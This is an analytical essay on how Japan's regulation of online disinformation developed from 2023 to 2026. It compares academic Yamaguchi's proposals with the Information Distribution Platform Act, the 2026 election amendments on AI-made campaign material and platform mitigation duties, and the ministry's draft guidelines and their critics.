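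One objection to most of these proposals is that companies can ignore them. Just before Yamaguchi spoke in March 2023, a representative of a Japanese association of social media companies described the association's draft code of conduct on abuse and false information. Members could choose whether to sign the code and which of their services it would cover. A company that broke its promises might have to leave the code. One member of the study group pointed out that users would assume every company in the association had signed.

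Two other members responded to Yamaguchi's presentation by suggesting measures that went further than his. Mori agreed that a ban on false information would be dangerous and that transparency was the better choice, but thought the problem was serious enough to require formal government involvement. Terada suggested that the group consider requiring individual companies to report regularly, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does.

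*To combat disinformation, Japan could draw lessons from Australia and Europe* (The Strategist, 2024), an article on an Australian policy institute's website, calls Japan's reliance on voluntary efforts insufficient and proposes minimum standards for moderation. The government would bring together platforms, fact-checkers and others to set the standards. A standard might require platforms to label trusted media and government agencies and rank their posts higher, though each company could decide the details. If a platform did not meet a standard, an authority could issue guidance or advice, but it could not remove or reorder individual posts.

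This proposal is similar to Yamaguchi's forum, but adds an official to follow up on what the participants agree. It would make failures public and give the government a reason to intervene. But it includes no fines, so a company that ignores a voluntary code might ignore official advice too. The suggested standard is also risky. During the pandemic, a rule that ranked government agencies higher would have favoured the government's side in any argument over whether it was hiding infections. The article recommends verifiable criteria for choosing trusted accounts and a way to complain, but the government would still have an interest in the result.

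Yamaguchi came closest to answering this a month earlier, in the joint statement. Toriumi and colleagues argue there that strict legal controls on platforms could suppress innovation and lead to state censorship, and that they would be "neither appropriate nor effective" at this stage, which leaves room for legislation later. The argument is much stronger against orders to delete content than against a duty to publish figures, because publishing figures gives officials no say over anyone's posts.

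In November 2023, Ochiai, another member of the information integrity study group, asked Yamaguchi about requiring platforms and media to show when content was AI-made. Yamaguchi ruled out regulating false information directly, but said that disclosure of AI-made content could be compulsory because, as far as he understood the law, it did not directly affect freedom of expression. Satirists might disagree if they had to label every picture. Yamaguchi left open whether to impose the duty by statute, as the Diet did with some other disclosures in 2024, or to persuade platforms to write it into their terms of service.

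## How the law changed from 2024 to 2026, and where Yamaguchi stands

The information integrity study group, where Ochiai had asked Yamaguchi about labels for AI-made content, published its final report in September 2024. Much of the report covers familiar topics such as media literacy, fact-checking, detection technology and international cooperation. The group also wanted the government to work out institutional measures for platforms. Under these measures, companies would deal faster with unlawful false content, assess how their services might damage the flow of information and take steps to limit that damage. The group also proposed better checks on online advertising and a framework for cooperation between companies, officials and fact-checkers.

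Assessing and limiting harm went further than the encouragement and disclosure Yamaguchi had asked for in November 2023. But a joint report doesn't reliably show what any one member argued for.

### The Information Distribution Platform Act

The Diet amended the provider liability law in May 2024, before the group finished its work. The amended law took effect under its new name on 1 April 2025, according to a notice from the industry council that drafts guidelines on the act. The law's main new duties apply only to large platforms that the ministry designates.

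If the post accusing the dentist of reusing needles is on a designated platform, she can now use a set procedure to request its removal. The company must offer a public way to submit requests, examine hers without delay and tell her within seven days whether it has removed the post, giving reasons if it refuses. If it needs longer, for example to ask the author for his side, it must tell her so within the same seven days and send its decision later. It must also publish its removal standards and normally inform an author whose post it takes down.

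The act requires companies to answer a removal request within seven days, but they may refuse it. This makes the act much milder than the German 24-hour rule that Yamaguchi criticised in 2021. A company that is unsure has less reason to delete content before assessing it.

The Japan Association of New Economy still objected to the deadline when the ministry consulted on the detailed rules in January 2025. The Platform Services Study Group had justified the deadline partly with a survey in which more than 80% of respondents said they would not accept a platform failing to act for longer than a week. The association thought the ministry needed a better basis. This was a reasonable objection, since a survey of people's patience does not show how long a careful examination takes. The association also feared that the act would extend to services nobody had discussed. The draft exempted services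 whose main purpose was not "interaction" between unspecified users, but the ministry had not defined interaction.

The ministry designated Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X in April 2025. The next month it added Dwango, Pinterest, CyberAgent and Shonan Seibu Home. On 31 August 2026 it designated four more operators, as INTERNET Watch (2026) reported in *Ministry Adds "pixiv" and "note" to Large Platforms*. They run the illustration site pixiv, the publishing service note, the anonymous forum Girls Channel and Suki-kirai.com, where people vote and comment on celebrities. All four services let users publish to strangers, so adding them does not seem to broaden the idea of a platform much.

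Designated companies must also publish a yearly report on the requests they received, how they responded, what they removed and how they rate their own performance. The first reports were due in 2026. They should include some of the figures on Japan that Yamaguchi wanted.

Companies still decide for themselves what counts as defamation until someone goes to court. In October 2026, Google, LINE Yahoo, Meta, TikTok and X gave the ministry's current panel written answers about how they handle defamatory and insulting posts. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in *Five Big Social Networks Differ on Removing Defamation*, reported that their approaches varied and that X referred to the judgment of the courts. One company might therefore promptly grant the dentist's removal request while another promptly refuses it.

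The request procedure is for people whose rights a post has violated, so the AI-generated flood pictures of 2022 would still fall outside it.

### The election amendments of July 2026

In July 2026 the Diet extended platform regulation beyond violations of rights, but only for elections. A council of the political parties had worked out the changes, and members of the Diet introduced the bill themselves. A lower house committee passed it unanimously on 25 June, according to *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper. An upper house committee passed it on 10 July, and the paper reported that the Communists again voted in favour. The bill became law on 13 July and takes effect on 1 March 2027, a few weeks before nationwide local elections.

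One part of the law gives voters more freedom to campaign. Until now, only parties and candidates could campaign by email. *Ordinary Voters Can Now Campaign by Email*, from the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), explains that other voters will be able to do so too, and that senders will no longer need recipients' prior consent or have to keep records. People under 18 still may not campaign.

The law also gives users a new duty to disclose when campaign material they distribute online contains images or video made or altered with AI. Akinai (2026), in *Draft Guidelines on Election Disinformation Recommend Measures to Big Social Networks*, notes that the Diet did not specify how, a gap that experts on a ministry study group pointed out. Utah, by comparison, prescribes both the wording of the label and the information about the file's origin that the maker must embed in the file. Under the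 Japanese law, people may disagree about whether a line of tiny text at the end of a video is enough.

A disclosure rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether a picture is true, so it avoids much of the danger of a ban. But it also misses a good deal of deception. A genuine recording of a candidate, edited without AI so that she seems to say the opposite of what she meant, needs no label. The rule also covers only images and video, so it would not apply to a thousand AI-written posts repeating the same lie.

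Designated platforms have a separate duty to take steps to reduce harm to fair elections, called mitigation measures. These cover unlawful information, false information, information that distorts the facts and, very broadly, anything else likely to damage the fairness of an election. But each company chooses measures to suit its service, the ministry cannot punish it for its choice, and the law does not require it to act on any particular post.

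The companies must also publish a yearly report on what they did and what resulted, and the ministry can enforce this requirement. It can demand information, and a company that refuses or lies can be fined up to ¥500,000. If a company fails to publish, the minister can recommend that it do so and then order it to. If the company disobeys the order, the person responsible can face up to a year in prison or a fine of up to ¥1 million, and the company can be fined up to ¥100 million. A platform that did very little but reported this accurately would face no penalty.

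### The draft guidelines

The law requires the minister to issue guidelines on mitigation measures. The ministry published a draft on 23 October 2026 and took comments until 24 November. The details may still change, because the ministry intends to finalize the text in light of the comments. It plans to bring the guidelines into force with the law on 1 March 2027.

Akinai lists nine areas in which the draft recommends measures. Platforms that pay users by the number of views would tighten the conditions for payment and stop paying people who post information likely to harm an election. Platforms would let users label AI-made content, but would also look for unlabelled AI-made content themselves and warn viewers about it. They would also show which users have verified their identity and which country or region they post from, and detect networks of bots or devices that post in bulk.

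A further recommendation is that platforms give prominence to official information from public bodies, candidates and parties, rank false information lower, and attach warnings to posts that fact-checkers consider probably false. Giving prominence to public bodies favours the government less if every candidate's official material gets the same treatment, but somebody still has to judge which posts are false and should be ranked lower.

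The remaining areas are staffing, removal of posts and accounts under the company's own terms, cooperation with election authorities and fact-checkers, and analysis with academics or research firms. The ministry considers it inappropriate to delete posts carelessly when other measures would be enough, and tells companies not to discriminate between users or opinions without good reason. It also says it is desirable for companies to publish their removal criteria in advance and explain decisions to the people affected.

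The draft gives no examples of information that harms an election because, the ministry explains, companies might treat a list as an instruction to delete or assume that anything missing from it was acceptable. The ministry does mention one kind of case that came up in the Diet, saying that malicious abuse of a candidate, including a sitting member, may qualify if it uses false or distorted facts and threatens the fairness of the election. The concern is reasonable, but Yamaguchi's slippery slope would probably begin here, because politicians often regard harsh criticism as abuse. For now, the lack of any penalty for leaving a post up limits the risk.

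### Yamaguchi's position in 2025 and 2026

Meanwhile, Yamaguchi had turned to writing about elections. In *Public Opinion Is Created by Online Firestorms*, an article for Keio University about his book of the same name, Yamaguchi (2026) wrote that the 2024 elections had prompted him to write the book. He thought that excitement on social media had begun to affect how people voted, and that short clips and fragments of information were pushing facts and context into the background. This claim is stronger than his survey experiment on political support could justify.

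Yamaguchi was also interested in the positive side of online campaigning. In July 2025, during the upper house campaign, he wrote an article for the business magazine *Toyo Keizai*. Its title, as listed on the magazine's page of his articles, mentions both the benefits of social media in elections and what people should watch out for. Both the magazine and the Keio article describe him as a professor; he was an associate professor in 2023.

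Two days after the election amendments became law, Yamaguchi (2026) warned in another *Toyo Keizai* article, *Signs of Involvement by Foreign Forces*, that foreign interference had become a realistic prospect in the 2025 upper house election. The article's summary also mentions the influence of AI and bots on public opinion, and its headline indicates that the article sets out his "institutional measures". According to the National Diet Library's catalogue, his book *A Society Filling with Lies* had come out a month earlier. The book's publisher supplied the article's photograph, so the article may draw on the book, but that is only a guess.

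The headline could suggest that he had become more willing to legislate. The Japanese word for "institutional", *seidoteki*, often refers to legislation, but it can equally refer to a monitoring body, a reporting procedure or a disclosure rule. A new disclosure law would fit what he had already accepted in 2023, but a new offence of spreading falsehoods would be a change in his position. It is unclear from the headline and summary which he meant, or whether he thought that week's amendments were enough.

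Foreign interference might also be easier to regulate without judging whether posts are true. A platform can remove 5,000 accounts because one operator controls them while pretending to be 5,000 Japanese voters, whether or not their posts are accurate. Yamaguchi prefers laws that affect only their target, and a rule against such deception fits that preference better than a rule on false content does. It would still need careful limits, because a government can accuse its domestic critics of serving a foreign power.

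### His 2023 proposals and the new rules

The table compares Yamaguchi's proposals with the two laws and the draft guidelines. The proposals come from his March and November 2023 slides and the discussions that followed them.

| Yamaguchi in 2023 | The rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No hasty ban on false information | No general ban; platforms must reduce harm to elections but choose how |
| Figures and explanations specific to Japan | Yearly publication under both laws; the draft asks for numbers on election measures where possible |
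| More data for researchers | No right of access; the draft recommends analysis with academics |
| No advertising income for sites with false information | The draft recommends stopping payments to users who post harmful election content |
| Prominent fact-checks | The draft recommends warnings on posts that fact-checkers consider probably false |
| Disclosure of AI-made content, possibly compulsory | Compulsory for images and video in online campaign material |
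| Strict action against existing crimes | Faster replies to victims from platforms; prosecution remains a separate matter |
| Media literacy teaching | Outside both laws |
| A forum of equals | The draft recommends cooperation, without a permanent forum |

The new rules leave much the same things unregulated as Yamaguchi's proposals do. But they rely more on compulsion, since by 2027 the largest companies will be legally required to act on election information and publish the results.

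The duty on elections also does better on one of the two tests he set for legislation in 2021 than on the other. After years of voluntary action, the government can fairly argue that it tried other measures first. It will find it harder to argue that a law on anything likely to harm the fairness of an election will affect only its target, because a company may respond by ranking all heated political posts lower, including accurate ones.

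None of this shows that Yamaguchi shaped the law. The parties wrote the election bill among themselves, and newspapers, platforms and several legal scholars had also warned the state against judging content.

### The critics and the official reply

Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University who specialises in elections and sits on a ministry study group, doubts that companies can do this job without clearer instructions. In an interview with J-CAST News (2026), *Election Commissions, Police and Companies Need a Framework for Cooperation*, he said that anyone who wants to police false information must first state the standard for calling it false. Otherwise, Japanese companies and foreign ones such as Google and X will naturally disagree about which measures are necessary. A company may also find it hard to explain why it treated a video of one politician as fake but not a video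 of another.

Kawamura described the law as something of a stopgap. Local elections were approaching and the prefectural governors wanted action, so the Diet could hardly avoid acting. But opposition parties were also questioning Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi over allegations about fake videos, and he thought a detailed debate would have taken time and brought up those allegations. If he is right, the episode also illustrates why politicians are poorly placed to write a standard for election falsehoods, since they have a personal interest in what counts as false.

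He would like election commissions, police and companies to work together. The same article mentions South Korea, where the national election commission made more than 10,000 deletion requests during a presidential election. A commission can act within days, which matters in a short campaign. But giving it this role would also mean that a public body tells platforms which political posts to remove, and a commission making 10,000 requests has little time to consider each one.

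In *Does Social Media Regulation Work?* (2026), Daisuke Furuta, a journalist who works on fact-checking, considers the draft guidelines reasonable and accepts that strict rules could chill speech. He objects instead that nobody outside the companies will be able to check whether the measures work. A platform can count the accounts it has stopped paying, but that count doesn't show whether voters then saw less false information. Furuta argues that the answer to that question will be credible only if outsiders can examine the data.

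He gives the recent election for governor of Okinawa as an example of what outsiders can find. Six regional newspapers, with Shibuya collecting the data, studied 7,819 YouTube videos about the race, which were played about 183 million times between the official start of the campaign and the close of voting. The official accounts of the two main candidates, Denny Tamaki and Genta Koja, drew only about 1.5% of those plays. Reporters watched the 100 most played videos and judged 60 of them negative about Tamaki, none positive about him, and none negative about Koja. The study found a strong imbalance that the candidates' own accounts would not have revealed. It does not measure false information, since a negative video may be accurate, and it does not show that the videos changed any votes.

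Such studies are becoming harder. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers used to follow posts. The limits at TikTok and X that Shibuya described in 2023 remain. In written answers to the ministry in October 2026, TikTok still offered no research tools in Japan, while X pointed to its expensive paid service and the data it publishes on Community Notes, which are corrections written by users. The European Union gives approved researchers a legal right to data from large platforms. Even so, the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

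Furuta believes self-regulation alone has clearly not done enough, and he reports that Brazilian judges said much the same at a fact-checking conference in 2025. But he thinks Japan needs better data before it can choose sensibly between stronger rules and voluntary action. People who fear censorship need that data as much as people who want stricter rules, because they too have to show what platforms removed and why.

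The law's supporters have mainly responded to calls for a tougher law. Ichiro Aisawa, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Diet that the bill left the choice of measures to companies, without penalties, to give the greatest possible consideration to free expression. Kuramae and Ito (2026), in *The Government Cannot Step In to Say "That Is Misinformation"*, asked Yoshimasa Hayashi, then the minister responsible, whether a yearly report could restrain platforms during a campaign that lasts only days or weeks. Hayashi admitted that this was difficult, but said the government could hardly intervene even against an obvious lie, because of the freedoms of expression and political activity. He recalled that the prewar Home Ministry had interfered in elections, and said that nobody would permit this today.

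This is close to Yamaguchi's argument, but uses a Japanese precedent instead of his Malaysian and Russian ones. It is a good answer to anyone who wants officials to decide which election posts are false, and a partial answer to Kawamura, since someone would still have to apply a general standard. It does not answer Furuta, because a law that let approved researchers study platform data would not require the government to judge posts.
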